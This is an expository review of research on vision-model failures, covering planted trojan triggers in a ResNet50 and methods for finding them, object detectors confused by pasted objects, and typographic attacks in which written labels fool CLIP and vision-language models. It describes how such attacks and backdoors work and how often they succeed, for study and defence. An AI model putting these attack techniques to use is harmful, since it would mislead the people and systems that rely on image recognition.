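The distinction is useful because the two types may need different remedies. More photographs of empty cartons might fix the first type, but it is less obvious which photographs would help the network separate birds from whales. But the researchers assigned examples to the two types by what seemed plausible. They could have checked by counting the cats in ImageNet's carton photographs, or by removing them and retraining the network. Without such a check, the coloured circles that make the network classify a bee as a fly are hard to assign to either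 type, since flowers or other colourful backgrounds could have contributed.

Sometimes there is no clear weakness to classify. Brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass each appeared in several of the patches that made the classifier mistake one breed of brown dog for another. The patches that made it confuse damselflies and dragonflies had little in common.

### A test with planted faults

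With an ordinary network, nobody knows which faults a search ought to find. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, got around this by planting 12 faults themselves. Each was a *trojan*, a hidden association between a trigger and a wrong answer, which they trained into a ResNet50 by altering a small share of its training images:

- Four triggers were small pictures pasted into a photograph. A clownfish anywhere in the image produced "albatross", while a strawberry produced "goose" only in photographs of red wolves.
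- Four were visual styles, such as giving the whole image the texture of elephant skin.
- Four were ordinary objects that already appeared in the photographs. The researchers relabelled about 1 in 1,500 images for each, so that a fork came to mean "cicada" and a sandwich "cellphone".

The ordinary objects, which are closest to natural recombinations, fooled the classifier least often, changing its answer in 31% to 43% of cases, compared with 92% to 98% for the pasted pictures.

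The researchers then applied nine methods that generate or search for images meant to reveal the trojans. Four were forms of *feature visualisation*, which produces an image that strongly activates a chosen unit or class. The others were TABOR (designed to reconstruct trojan triggers), the pixel patches of Brown and colleagues, two versions of the generator-based patches, and SNAFUE. Each method supplied ten images per trojan. The test used 1,000 people, with 100 assigned to each method and 100 to all nine together. They tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

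SNAFUE, both generator-based methods and one form of feature visualisation did best, but no single method helped people find the trigger more than half the time on average. TABOR and the two feature visualisations that built images out of waves showed no compelling sign of success, and no method was generally successful with styles. People scored highest when they saw the images from all nine methods, although the improvement was not statistically significant. Casper and colleagues reasonably conclude that using several methods is better than looking for a single best one.

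They also tested 16 *saliency* methods, which highlight the parts of an image that contributed to an answer. These methods had an unfair advantage because they received images that already contained the trigger, but most still struggled to beat a simple edge detector at locating it. Only one method consistently beat the edge detector on both networks tested. It covers up parts of the image in turn and records the effect.

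The test is probably easier than finding natural faults. Trojans tend to be unusually strong associations, and the test offers only eight options, while a natural fault could involve any object in the world. Failing the test is therefore a reason to have some doubt about a method, but passing it is weaker evidence that the method can find natural faults.

In a follow-up competition, entrants had to identify four secret triggers without multiple-choice options. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that the triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. The SNAFUE entry identified only the spoon. Its guesses were a barrel for the carrot, which produced the label "drum", and boxing gloves for the potted plant, which produced "punching bag". Both guesses resemble or accompany the target class, which is the same weakness that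 let African elephants through.

Two other entries named all four. One measured how sensitive the network was to thousands of concepts described in words, and the other trained a generator to produce patches. Both also compared the altered network with a clean one, which is sensible in a competition but impossible for a network with natural faults, because no clean version of it exists.

FEUD, an entry that found three of the four, optimised a patch and captioned it with CLIP. It then used the caption to redraw the patch with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), FEUD's makers found that the caption helped people interpret abstract patterns. Redrawing may make the picture clearer to people but remove whatever the network was responding to.

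The entry that trained a generator also beat the previous best of 49% on the original 12 triggers. Across the two rounds, people had found each pasted picture and each ordinary object with the help of at least one method, but styles remained difficult.

### Later searches

Newer image generators can draw a whole scene, so a search no longer has to paste one rectangle into another. Gandelsman and colleagues used one to make pictures meant to fool CLIP. Their program looked for words that share important neurons with the wrong class. A language model then wrote descriptions that combined some of these words with the correct class, and the image generator drew them. The researchers removed any picture that showed the wrong class or lacked the correct one.

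CLIP had to choose between two classes for each generated picture. It classified dogs as deer in 23 of 100 pictures, while the other four tasks, such as getting ships classified as trucks, produced between 5 and 8 errors per 100. These rates are modest, but choosing neurons at random produced at most about one error per 100, so knowledge of the network's internals made a real difference.

Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, combine generation with a search for real photographs, as SNAFUE does, but on a far larger scale. They look for photographs in which a vision-language model reports an object that isn't there. Their program adjusts the input to a diffusion model to minimise

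−log p("Yes") − log(1 − q)

Here p("Yes") is the probability that the model answers "Yes" when asked whether a picture contains, for instance, a leopard, and q is an object detector's confidence that it does. The sum is small only if the model answers "Yes" and the detector finds no leopard. The program then searches billions of photographs from the web for similar ones, keeps those that cause the same error, and looks for more like them to confirm that the error is systematic.

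For 380 kinds of object and three models, DASH found about 950,000 photographs in which a model detected an object that wasn't there, such as beads mistaken for a leopard. The photographs formed more than 19,000 clusters. A simpler version, which asked a language model to suggest misleading scenes, found mostly obvious associations, such as sheet music for a cello. The optimised version found 56% more clusters and moved further from the initial suggestions.

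Because the detector could be wrong, Augustin and colleagues inspected ten photographs for each object from one model's results. The object was present in 5.2% of them and the case was ambiguous in another 7.8%, so the great majority of the errors were real. The photographs also fooled other models, on average between 11% and 60% of the time. A Qwen2-VL model with 72 billion parameters did hardly better than one with 7 billion.

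DASH is limited in finding recombinations, however, because it can return only photographs that are already online, and it needs many similar ones to count an error as systematic. A new combination of objects will rarely appear in enough photographs. SNAFUE can create one by pasting, but the resulting picture looks less natural.

An image generator can also add the objects. *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses one with fixed instructions rather than a search. For example, the generator edits a photograph of a dog to include a birdcage, a nest, a feather and a bird feeder, which all suggest "bird" without showing one. The paper rejects an image if the dog has disappeared or a real bird has appeared. It had to regenerate only 367 of 48,600 images, so producing controlled scenes of this kind is no longer very difficult.

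Researchers are also automating the choice of what to test. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), an AI agent proposes a cue that a classifier might rely on, such as a corporate setting for "suit", and tests it on images with and without that cue. If its explanation predicts the new results poorly, the agent starts again. Carter and colleagues did something similar by hand when they tested their interpretation of an icon. *Blind Spot Navigation* (2025) uses a language model to evolve lists of concepts that make vision-language models fail.

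A narrower search can be enough when the attacker has already chosen an object. *Fall Leaf Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* (2024) varied the type, size, colour and angle of a tree leaf on a traffic sign and reported a high rate of misclassification. Some of these errors may have occurred because the leaf hid part of the sign, not because of how the leaf looked. But leaves stick to signs on their own, so an attacker could plausibly deny having put one there.

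All these programs can mistake a correct answer for a failure, since an edit may change the right answer. *VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) addresses this for vision-language models, which it tests by changing the image, the question, or both. When a model fails on the combination, *VLTest* checks that the model succeeds on the original and on each change alone. A second model must also confirm that the right answer stayed the same throughout. These checks rejected 22.5% of the apparent joint failures, so a search without them could considerably overcount failures.

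Duan and colleagues also asked whether the two changes have a larger combined effect than the sum of their separate effects. For each input they computed a margin, the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one, and predicted the joint margin by adding the two separate shifts. This sum was enough to predict the error in 83.5% of the confirmed joint failures for which they had scores. One of the two changes was to the wording, so the figure may not apply to pairs of objects, but it is consistent with the whale and baseball example, where two pieces of evidence that are harmless alone together lead the classifier to answer "shark".

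## An elephant in a living room: object detectors

Rosenfeld and colleagues cut an object out of one photograph, slid it across another and recorded an object detector's output at each position. They used no optimisation, unlike the programs in the previous section, which search through many candidate pictures for one that fools a network.

The best-known example in "The Elephant in the Room" pastes an elephant into a photo of a living room. The photo comes from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes in which people have outlined objects of 80 kinds. The detector was trained on COCO, so its training images included both elephants and chairs. It found the pasted elephant at some positions, but at others it missed the elephant completely or labelled it "chair". Depending on where the elephant stood, the detector also stopped detecting a cup or a book elsewhere in the room, or relabelled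 a chair as a couch.

To avoid relying on one contrived picture, the researchers also randomly chose pairs of photographs and an object to move from one to the other. They shifted the object in steps of ten pixels, which gave about a thousand pictures per pair. All five detectors they tried made errors of this sort. In a photograph of hot dogs on a table, a pasted keyboard partly covered one hot dog, and the strongest detector labelled that hot dog a sandwich and a doughnut. When the keyboard was elsewhere, the detector reported a couch under the table and a teddy bear in place of a hot dog.

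Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that a network should be able to cope with objects it has never seen together, because no training set can reasonably cover every pair (COCO's 80 kinds of object already make 3,160) and people manage without one that does. The failure also doesn't require an unfamiliar pair. When they copied objects to new places within the same photograph, which added no new kind of object to the scene, the errors continued. A cow's foot near a television was labelled a "remote", and the bottom of a partly covered plant near a person's hand was labelled a handbag or a cup. These examples come from only four photographs.

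### Counting the changes

To measure the effect on the original objects, Rosenfeld and colleagues matched the detector's boxes before and after pasting. Two boxes can match only if they have the same label, and each matched pair has an overlap between 0 and 1. The score for a position is

S = (sum of the overlaps of the matched boxes) / max(N_after − 1, N_before)

N_before and N_after are the numbers of boxes in the two pictures. Subtracting 1 allows for a box around the pasted object. The score is 1 if every original box stays exactly where it was, and falls when boxes move, vanish or appear.

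Suppose a detector finds four objects in a photograph. After the pasting, it finds the new object and three of the original ones, each with an overlap of 0.9. The score is 2.7 / 4 = 0.675. A threshold of 0.7 counts this position as affected, but a threshold of 0.5 does not, even though the detector has lost a quarter of what it had found. (The caption of the paper's results table describes the threshold differently, as a minimum overlap for each pair of boxes.)

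The table shows the average share of affected positions across 29 photographs.

| Positions included | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20.6% | 31.3% | 75.6% |
| All, ignoring changes of label | 15.9% | 25.7% | 75.5% |
| New object covers at most 20% of any original box | 6.7% | 8.2% | 51.3% |
| New object covers none of the original boxes | 4.5% | 4.95% | 22.4% |

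The 20.6% figure overstates the problem, because an elephant standing in front of a cup hides it. The most informative figure is 4.5%, for positions where the new object covered nothing. A careless observer could miss a problem this rare, but someone who can choose among a thousand positions would find dozens that cause it. The 0.99 column mostly reflects slight shifts in the boxes, which seldom matter.

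The experiment had no control in which a featureless shape replaced the object, so it cannot separate the effect of an elephant from the effect of any edit of that size. It also compared the detector's output with its earlier output, not with what was actually in the image, so some of the changes could be corrections.

In *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems*, Wang and Su (2019) ran a much larger test of the same effect on eight detectors, including commercial services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. Their program pasted in an extra object of a kind already in the photograph, scaled to match, without covering any existing object. It then checked whether the detections of the other objects had changed. They had in 38,345 of 292,206 pictures (13.1%), and the rate for individual detectors ranged from 10.5% to 15.6%. The errors that Wang and Su inspected by hand were all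 missed objects or boxes around nothing, and none were wrong labels.

The program favoured positions near existing objects and then searched for more errors around those it had found, so the 13.1% is not a rate for random placement. In a preliminary trial, a pasted bird caused errors in about 10% of pictures when placed at random and in 17% when placed close to an existing object. The effect thus weakens with distance from existing objects but does not require contact with them.

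A similar effect may occur outside object detection. Rosenfeld and colleagues uploaded a couple of their pictures to Google's Vision service, which also reads text. The service read a distant sign as "dog bi" when a keyboard was in one place and as "La Cop" when it was in another.

### Why a distant object might matter

Rosenfeld and colleagues suspect that most of these errors come from *feature interference*, in which features from other things get mixed into the evidence for an object. They describe two ways this can happen.

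The first way a nearby object can affect a detection is by falling inside the same rectangle. Many detectors work in two stages, proposing rectangles that might contain something and then classifying each one. To classify a rectangle, the detector pools the features inside it, keeping the strongest response in each part. Because a cat doesn't fill its rectangle, the pooled features also describe the sofa behind the cat and anything that overlaps a corner.

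The other route is through the *receptive field* of each feature in the later layers, meaning the area of the picture that can influence that feature. This area often extends well beyond the box, so an object outside can change the features inside.

They tested this idea on a picture in which YOLOv3, a fast single-stage detector, had labelled a partly visible cat "zebra":

1. They blacked out everything outside the cat's box. The label stayed "zebra", so pixels inside the box were enough to cause the error.
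2. They also blacked out everything inside the box that wasn't cat. The label became "cat".
3. They filled the area outside the box with random noise. The label became "dog".

Pixels both inside and outside the box could therefore spoil the label, even though the cat itself was recognisable. However, the test used only one picture. YOLOv3 also classifies from a single cell of a feature grid and does not pool features from a rectangle, so the test supports interference in general more than the pooling explanation.

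The elephant could also change detections elsewhere in the picture through *non-maximum suppression*. Detectors usually produce many overlapping boxes for each object, and this clean-up step keeps the box with the highest score and deletes those that overlap it heavily. Imagine three boxes in a row, where A overlaps B and B overlaps C. Normally A scores highest, so the step deletes B and keeps C. If the elephant covers part of A and the detector no longer produces that box, the step may keep B and delete C, even though the elephant doesn't touch C.

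Learned context is another possible explanation. Most detectors have no explicit rules about which things belong together, but training rewards them for using an object's surroundings. A small object near a television, for example, is often a remote control. One of the five detectors found a person beside a pasted keyboard, possibly because of learned context. Context can reach the classifier by the same routes as interference, but it usually helps, so removing it would reduce accuracy.

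"The Elephant in the Room" also mentions Azulay and Weiss's observation that pooling layers make a network's output sensitive to small shifts. That could explain why moving an object by a few pixels sometimes changes its label, but not why the detector stops detecting a cup on the other side of the room.

### The objection about pasted edges

Their remaining suggestion is that the cut edges may cause the errors, because cutting an object out along its outline leaves an abrupt edge that real photographs rarely contain. If so, the whole experiment measures the effect of pasting rather than of unusual scenes. Copying an object within one photograph doesn't rule this out, because the copies have cut edges too.

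*Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* includes a small test of whether an edge alone triggers a detection. Grounding DINO, prompted with "object on the street", detected plain white ovals on the road in 175 of 179 pictures and grey ones in 162. Patches of road copied from elsewhere in the scene, which have sharp edges but show nothing new, produced a detection in only 1 of 16. Contrast therefore matters a great deal, while an edge by itself rarely triggers a detection.

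Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026), in *ContextShift*, provide stronger evidence. They moved COCO objects onto new backgrounds and tried five degrees of blending, from raw cutting and pasting to heavy smoothing. The size of the effect varied but the pattern did not. They also measured how well each object suited its background, using normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(a, b) = log[ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ] / −log p(a, b)

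Here p(a) is the share of pictures that contain object a, p(b) is the share that show scene type b, and p(a, b) is the share with both. The value is 1 if the two always occur together, 0 if they do so as often as chance predicts, and −1 if they never do.

The share of objects for which a detector produced any roughly correct box fell by 22.5% on the least suitable fifth of backgrounds, but by only 3.6% on the middle fifth. The objects were blended in the same way throughout, so their edges can't explain the gap. The share also fell by 9.9% on the most suitable backgrounds, perhaps because the pasted objects had the wrong lighting or scale for scenes that were common in the detector's training data.

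Zlotnikov and colleagues found a weaker version of the pattern in unaltered COCO photographs. Average precision, which combines the share of objects found with the share of predicted boxes that are correct, was 23% to 35% lower for the least suitable fifth of pairings than for the middle fifth. Objects in odd places may also be smaller or harder to see, so context may not account for the whole difference.

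All of these results concern the object that is out of place. The studies of the effect on the *other* objects, by Rosenfeld and colleagues and by Wang and Su, both relied on pasting, so the objection to pasting still applies to that effect.

### Floating mugs and microwaves in bathrooms

Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *When Pigs Fly*, avoided cut edges by building their scenes in a 3D simulator. They placed objects of 36 kinds in seven virtual apartments and broke one rule at a time:

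- **Gravity:** the object floats 25 centimetres above its support.
- **Co-occurrence:** it stands somewhere people consider unlikely, such as a microwave in a bathroom.
- **Gravity and co-occurrence:** it hangs on a wall, window or doorway in a room where it doesn't belong.
- **Size:** it is two, three or four times its normal size.

For comparison, they also rendered the object in its normal place and against plain grey or noise. The full set has 15,773 pictures.

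Each experiment tested 400 people on the same scenes as the models. Participants saw a box marking the object's location for one second, then the picture for a fifth of a second, and typed one word to name the object. The models also received the location, so the task tested recognition rather than the ability to find objects. The models had learned from real photographs.

Every violation made people less accurate, even when the object was enlarged, although bigger objects are normally easier to recognise. A small object that floated in the wrong room was much harder to name than one with no background. CRTNet, which the researchers designed to weigh the object against its surroundings, showed the same broad pattern but was less accurate than people, particularly on small objects. Across the six conditions and two object sizes, its accuracy correlated with human accuracy at 0.89, compared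 with 0.73 for a version of Faster R-CNN, the family of detectors that had trouble with the elephant. Context can therefore harm recognition even when an image has no cut edges.

Bomatter and colleagues then used an existing set of pasted photographs, which makes it possible to compare how much pasting and the wrong scene each reduce accuracy. The table gives the percentage of objects named correctly. Small objects span 0.5 to 1 degree of the visual field and larger ones 3.5 to 4.5 degrees.

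| | Original photograph | Pasted into a fitting scene | Pasted into an unfitting scene | Minimal context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, small objects | 56.0 | 18.8 | 5.9 | 10.1 |
| CRTNet, small objects | 50.2 | 43.9 | 10.6 | 17.4 |
| Faster R-CNN, small objects | 24.9 | 10.9 | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| People, larger objects | 78.9 | 66.0 | 38.8 | 62.0 |
| CRTNet, larger objects | 91.5 | 87.3 | 51.1 | 76.6 |
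| Faster R-CNN, larger objects | 65.1 | 53.2 | 39.0 | 42.9 |

In every row, an unfitting scene gives worse results than almost no scene. For larger objects, Faster R-CNN lost 12 points when the objects were pasted into a fitting scene and another 14 when the scene was unfitting. The objection about pasting is therefore serious for this detector, though the 12 points also include the effects of errors in scale and lighting. CRTNet lost only 4 points from pasting and another 36 from the unfitting scene.

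### How people differ

On larger objects in unfitting scenes, people scored 38.8% and Faster R-CNN 39.0%. People had only a fifth of a second, so these scores don't show that they see no better than a detector. Rosenfeld and colleagues cite work by the psychologist Irving Biederman showing that people can recognise objects out of context but need more time.

A slower task gives a very different result. In *Stranger Things*, Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked people to list every kind of object they could identify in generated scenes. People named the main object in 98.3% of scenes where it appeared alone and in 97.3% of those where it appeared with objects it never accompanies in COCO's training photographs. A classifier built on DINOv3, a large modern vision model, dropped from 98% to 67% on the same scenes. The main objects were clearly visible, so poor rendering can't explain the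 classifier's errors.

Seeing an object in unusual surroundings mostly seems to slow people down, whereas it led this classifier to a wrong answer. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because human vision makes a second pass, in which signals travel back down the visual system after a first impression and dampen the response to whatever surrounds the object of interest. The detectors they tested had no such step. None of these experiments tested whether people also miss a cup when an elephant appears across the room.

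### Newer detectors

The full elephant experiment involved moving a foreign object across photographs and scoring the detection of everything else. No published test appears to have repeated all of it on detectors from 2024 to 2026, but several studies have repeated parts of it.

The street-scene experiments come closest to sliding an object across an image. For each of several road scenes, the researchers made 2,000 copies and had an image generator paint a random object at a random place on the road in each copy. Grounding DINO found nearly every object in some areas and repeatedly missed objects in others. These blind spots remained when the object was always a robot, but they moved when the scene or the wording of the request changed. YOLO-World, a detector from 2024, missed objects across most of the road.

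Gairola and colleagues tested whether detectors do worse when an object appears with unusual partners. For each kind of object, they separated COCO photographs in which it appears with typical partners from those in which it appears with atypical ones. They measured typicality with NPMI, which compares how often two objects appear together with how often they would by chance. Average precision, on a scale of 0 to 100, was lower with atypical partners by 9.5 points for a small version of the detector Co-DINO, 5.4 for a larger version and 6.3 for Grounding DINO.

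They also generated whole scenes, which have no pasted edges. A retrained Co-DINO scored 88.2 with typical partners and 81.9 with atypical ones, and the gap widened as they added partners. Grounding DINO scored 93.3 and 90.9, which suggests that it handles atypical partners well. But this result may overstate its ability, because the benchmark's makers used Grounding DINO to reject scenes with unintended objects, and so probably removed some of the pictures in which it would have raised false alarms. They also discarded scenes in which another model, SAM3, could not find every intended object, which may have made the benchmark easier for all detectors.

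*Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context* (Yang, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) reports far lower figures for objects that an image generator painted into COCO photographs, usually where they didn't belong. YOLOv8x found 67.9% of the objects that people could identify in a sample of 1,000 pictures, the newer YOLOv11x found 50.9%, and Grounding DINO found 38.7%. These numbers are weak evidence about the effect of context, because there is no matching figure for objects that fit their scenes and some of the painted objects were of poor quality.

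The five detectors in *ContextShift* include the recent designs YOLO26M, RF-DETR and D-FINE. When Zlotnikov and colleagues moved an object within its own photograph, misses rose by 16% on average, ranging from no change for YOLO26M to a 41% rise for Faster R-CNN. (The summary table shows the average as a fall, but the figures for the five models give a rise.) Replacing the background of single-object photographs with a natural scene increased misses much more, by 90% to 227%.

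Rosenfeld and colleagues found that detectors reported kites, knives and teddy bears that weren't there, but here false alarms fell by a third or more. Part of that drop is due to the researchers choosing backgrounds with no detectable objects. The detectors mostly failed by producing no box at all for the object, and lowering the confidence threshold recovered only some of the misses. Non-maximum suppression also cannot fully explain the misses, because YOLO26M works without it and still missed 159% more objects.

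It is harder to tell whether a new object still affects how these detectors handle distant objects. When Zlotnikov and colleagues scored every object in a photograph after moving one, misses rose by 2% to 8%. That count includes the moved object, so it does not show how many of the additional misses were other objects.

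## A handwritten label on an apple: models that read

Writing on an object can also mislead a network. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) put paper labels on everyday objects and tested how CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images and their captions, classified them. CLIP recognised a Granny Smith apple, but when the apple had a piece of paper with the word "iPod" on it, CLIP classified it as an iPod "with near certainty", as DeepMind researcher Rohin Shah put it in the Alignment Newsletter. Goh and colleagues call this a *typographic attack*.

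### How CLIP chooses a caption

CLIP has one half for images and one for text, and each half turns its input into a list of numbers. In training, the halves learned to produce similar lists for a picture and its caption, and dissimilar lists for a picture and another picture's caption.

To use CLIP as a classifier, someone writes a caption for each possible answer, such as "a photo of an iPod". CLIP scores each caption by the cosine similarity between the caption's list and the picture's, the same measure that SNAFUE uses to compare images, and the caption with the highest score is the answer. To get probabilities, CLIP multiplies the scores by a constant, about 100 in the released models, and applies softmax, which turns small differences into near certainty. Suppose the labelled apple scores 0.24 with "a photo of a Granny Smith" and 0.30 with "a photo of an iPod" (both numbers are invented).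 After the multiplication the scores are 6 apart, and "iPod" gets a probability of 99.8%. So CLIP can give "iPod" a very high probability even when the picture's list still contains plenty of information about the apple.

### Neurons that respond to a thing and its name

In 2005, neuroscientists described human neurons that responded to one person, such as the actor Halle Berry, in photographs, drawings and images of the person's name. Goh and colleagues found similar units in CLIP and call them *multimodal neurons*. One responds to photographs, comics and drawings of Spider-Man, and to the written word "spider". In the older model InceptionV1, a unit that detects people responds to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawings or text.

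CLIP learned to read, although nobody designed it to. Pictures on the internet often contain words that their captions repeat, so reading presumably helped CLIP match pictures to captions. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, was the first to notice that it was learning to read.

When an object and its name activate the same neuron, the later steps of the calculation receive only the strength of the activation, not its cause. A paper label with the word "iPod" can therefore raise the score for "iPod" much as a real iPod would. The apple still activates its own neurons, but the label can outweigh them. A multimodal neuron responds to things that share a meaning but look nothing alike, unlike the multi-use feature behind the baseball and the shark, which responded to two things that look alike. CLIP also has neurons that seem to respond to words with similar spellings, including one for Philadelphia,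 the Philippines and the name Philip.

### How often the words worked

For a larger test, Goh and colleagues digitally wrote a word eight times over each photograph. With "iPod" written over a meerkat, CLIP gave 95.5% to "iPod" and 0.2% to "meerkat". With "pizza" written over a chihuahua, it gave 83.7% to "pizza". Without the text, it had given only 17.5% to "Chihuahua" and much of the rest to other breeds.

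The text doesn't have to name the wrong answer. OpenAI's announcement of the research describes a "finance" neuron that responds to piggy banks and to strings of dollar signs. Dollar signs placed over a photograph of a poodle made CLIP classify the dog as a piggy bank. According to Vice's *ultra sophisticated computer vision defeated by pen and paper*, the same trick worked on a chainsaw, horse chestnuts and a vaulted ceiling.

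The researchers then measured success on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, counting an attack as successful only if the intended wrong class came top and had not been top already. Their best attacks succeeded 97% of the time while changing about 7% of the pixels. Other words did much worse, as these rates from *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* show:

| Text written on the photograph | Intended wrong answer | Success rate |
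|---|---|---|
| "trash" | Waste container | 95.4% |
| "shark" | Great white shark | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| Dollar signs | Piggy bank | 36.4% |

The poodle is thus an impressive example of a fairly unreliable attack. The researchers also selected which words to use, either by looking for text-sensitive neurons or by trying short class names and keeping the effective ones, so the success rates don't measure how well an arbitrary word would work.

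Although a false label can mislead CLIP, a correct one improves its accuracy. In *Pixels still beat text*, Stanislav Fort pasted handwritten class names onto pictures from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. With the correct name on every picture, CLIP's accuracy rose from 87.37% to 100%. Fort could still change CLIP's answer with an imperceptible change to the pixels, and then change it back by adding a new label.

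### Paper, apple and word

A labelled apple is a borderline case of recombination. Paper and apples are ordinary objects, and apples marked "iPod" are surely rare in the training data. But the paper matters only because of the writing on it, and writing, unlike a baseball, has a meaning of its own. Labels are also usually true, so someone who sees an opaque jar marked "sugar" has good reason to believe the label.

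*QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) tested whether misleading text fools models through its appearance or its meaning. Two vision-language models answered 600 questions about pictures that contained misleading text. They got 57.1% right, compared with 88.9% when the text was absent. Blurring the text, rotating it or changing its font raised accuracy only to 64.6%. Changing or removing its meaning, such as by replacing "pen" with "object" or scrambling the letters, raised accuracy to 86.6%. This shows that the mere presence of lettering isn't the main problem. The changes in appearance left the text mostly readable, so the result offers little evidence about heavily degraded writing.

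An attentive person who looked at the apple would find the word "iPod" but no iPod, so "iPod" is still a wrong answer to the question of what the object is. (Text can also carry instructions, and researchers have tested written commands on assistants and misleading labels on household robots, the latter in *Not What You Asked For* (2026).)

### Do the captions force the error?

Shah disputed that CLIP mistakes the apple for an iPod. CLIP has to complete a caption like "an image of ..." with a single ImageNet class, and no class describes an apple with a label on it. Perhaps CLIP represents the whole scene correctly, and "iPod" scores highest only because no other class fits better.

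One can check this by offering a better caption, such as "an apple with a label saying iPod". In the invented example, if that caption scored 0.33, it would get 95% and "iPod" about 5%, even though the image's list of numbers would be the same. The writer Gwern Branwen replied to Shah that people had already solved the problem this way. Shah then reported, without giving figures, that better captions significantly reduced the errors, and took this to show that CLIP does "know" it is looking at an apple with paper on it.

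That conclusion is slightly too strong. The longer caption mentions both an apple and an iPod, so it could score well even if CLIP detected both concepts but not which was the object and which was the written word. A stricter test would also include the caption "an iPod with a label saying apple".

There is better evidence that information about the object survives. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) looked for the *attention heads* in CLIP models that focus on text. Attention heads are components that pass information from some parts of the picture to others. On one set of photographs with misleading labels, a large CLIP model named the written word 42% of the time and the object 53% of the time. When the researchers stopped 15 heads from passing on information from the picture, the model named the word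 about 15% of the time and the object 76% of the time. The other heads must already have been supplying usable information about the object.

However, a narrow list of captions can't explain every error of this kind. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models* (Teker, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) adapts the Stroop test from psychology, in which people name the ink colour of a printed word. People are slower and make more mistakes when the word and the ink disagree, as when "RED" is printed in blue. CLIP was given ten captions of the form "The text is written in blue color", one for each ink, so an exactly right caption was always available. When word and ink conflicted, CLIP chose the right caption only about 20% of the time and the newer SigLIP-2 did so 5–6% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing.

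CLIP can detect the colours. When scrambled letters replaced the words, about 78% of its answers matched the ink. With real words, the text influenced its answers more than the colour did, even though every caption asked about the colour. So Shah is right that the answer "iPod" doesn't show that CLIP failed to detect the apple, but better captions won't always be enough to make its answers reflect what it has detected.

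### Sticky notes in real photographs

Goh and colleagues' systematic test used digital lettering. Early collections of photographs with real labels were small or repetitive. PAINT has 110 pictures, a set by Materzyńska and colleagues has 180 with eight different words, and RTA-100 has 1,000 with 100 words. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,162 photographs covering 660 kinds of object, each showing an object beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. The 206 words include "taxi", "pedestrian" and "no left turn".

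They also copied each photograph and covered the writing in the copy with the colour of the note. This is a good control because the note stays in the picture. The models had to choose between the name of the object and the word on the note. Across 99 CLIP-type models, the writing lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points. The table shows the results for one of OpenAI's original CLIP models and for several vision-language models that answer in text.

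| Model | Correct, writing covered | Correct, writing visible |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-L-14-336) | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion parameters | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 99.1% | 52.0% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

The blank notes did almost no harm, which confirms that the words cause the errors. The LLaVA results are also relevant to Shah's argument. Both LLaVA models process images with the CLIP model in the first row, yet the larger one chose the object far more often than CLIP did on its own. A stronger language model can apparently make better use of CLIP's visual information, although LLaVA also receives more detail than the single list of numbers per picture that CLIP uses on its own.

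Larger CLIP-type models were no more robust than small ones, but training data made a clear difference. With the writing visible, one model design scored 88.7% after training on an unfiltered collection of web images and 71.2% after training on a version that kept only the image-caption pairs OpenAI's CLIP had rated as good matches. Such a filter probably favours pictures that contain the words of their captions, which would encourage the model to rely on written text.

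Westerhoff and colleagues added the warning "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" to the question, but the models remained about as susceptible as before. Teker and colleagues found that telling a model to ignore the written word could even lower accuracy: Qwen2-VL named the ink colour correctly 31% of the time with that instruction and 60% with a shorter question that didn't mention the word. The two questions also differed in other ways, and across nine further wordings the model's accuracy ranged from 24% to 97%.

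By 2026, an unrelated word on a sticky note had become a weak attack against the better models. On the SCAM photographs, Lu and colleagues measured 78.7% accuracy for InternVL3.5-8B, 89.7% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 92.9% for LLaVA-OneVision-8B and 99.1% for GPT-4.1-mini.

Misleading text lowers accuracy much more when it is written to suit the picture. Lu and colleagues also used a benchmark in which a vision-language model writes the misleading text for each image. Accuracy on this benchmark was 4.5% for InternVL, 17.1% for Qwen, 11.3% for LLaVA-OneVision and 54.8% for GPT-4.1-mini. Harder questions can explain only part of this drop. Qwen and LLaVA-OneVision averaged 88.9% on text-free versions of a sample drawn equally from this benchmark and two others, so they must have averaged at least 67% on this one even if they made no mistakes on the others.

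Models can't simply ignore all writing, because many questions require them to read a sign or a price. *Read or Ignore?* (2025) therefore pairs questions about the same scene, one that depends on the text and one that the text should not affect, and finds that recent models fail to balance reading the text with ignoring it. Liu and colleagues tested newer models on the questions where text should be ignored, and Qwen3-VL-8B answered 70.1% correctly, InternVL3.5-14B 53.1% and Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters 48.2%. Some of those errors may be due to difficult pictures rather than the text. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which probably handle a stray sticky note well but may still be fooled by text tailored to the scene.

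## Vision-language models and objects in unlikely scenes

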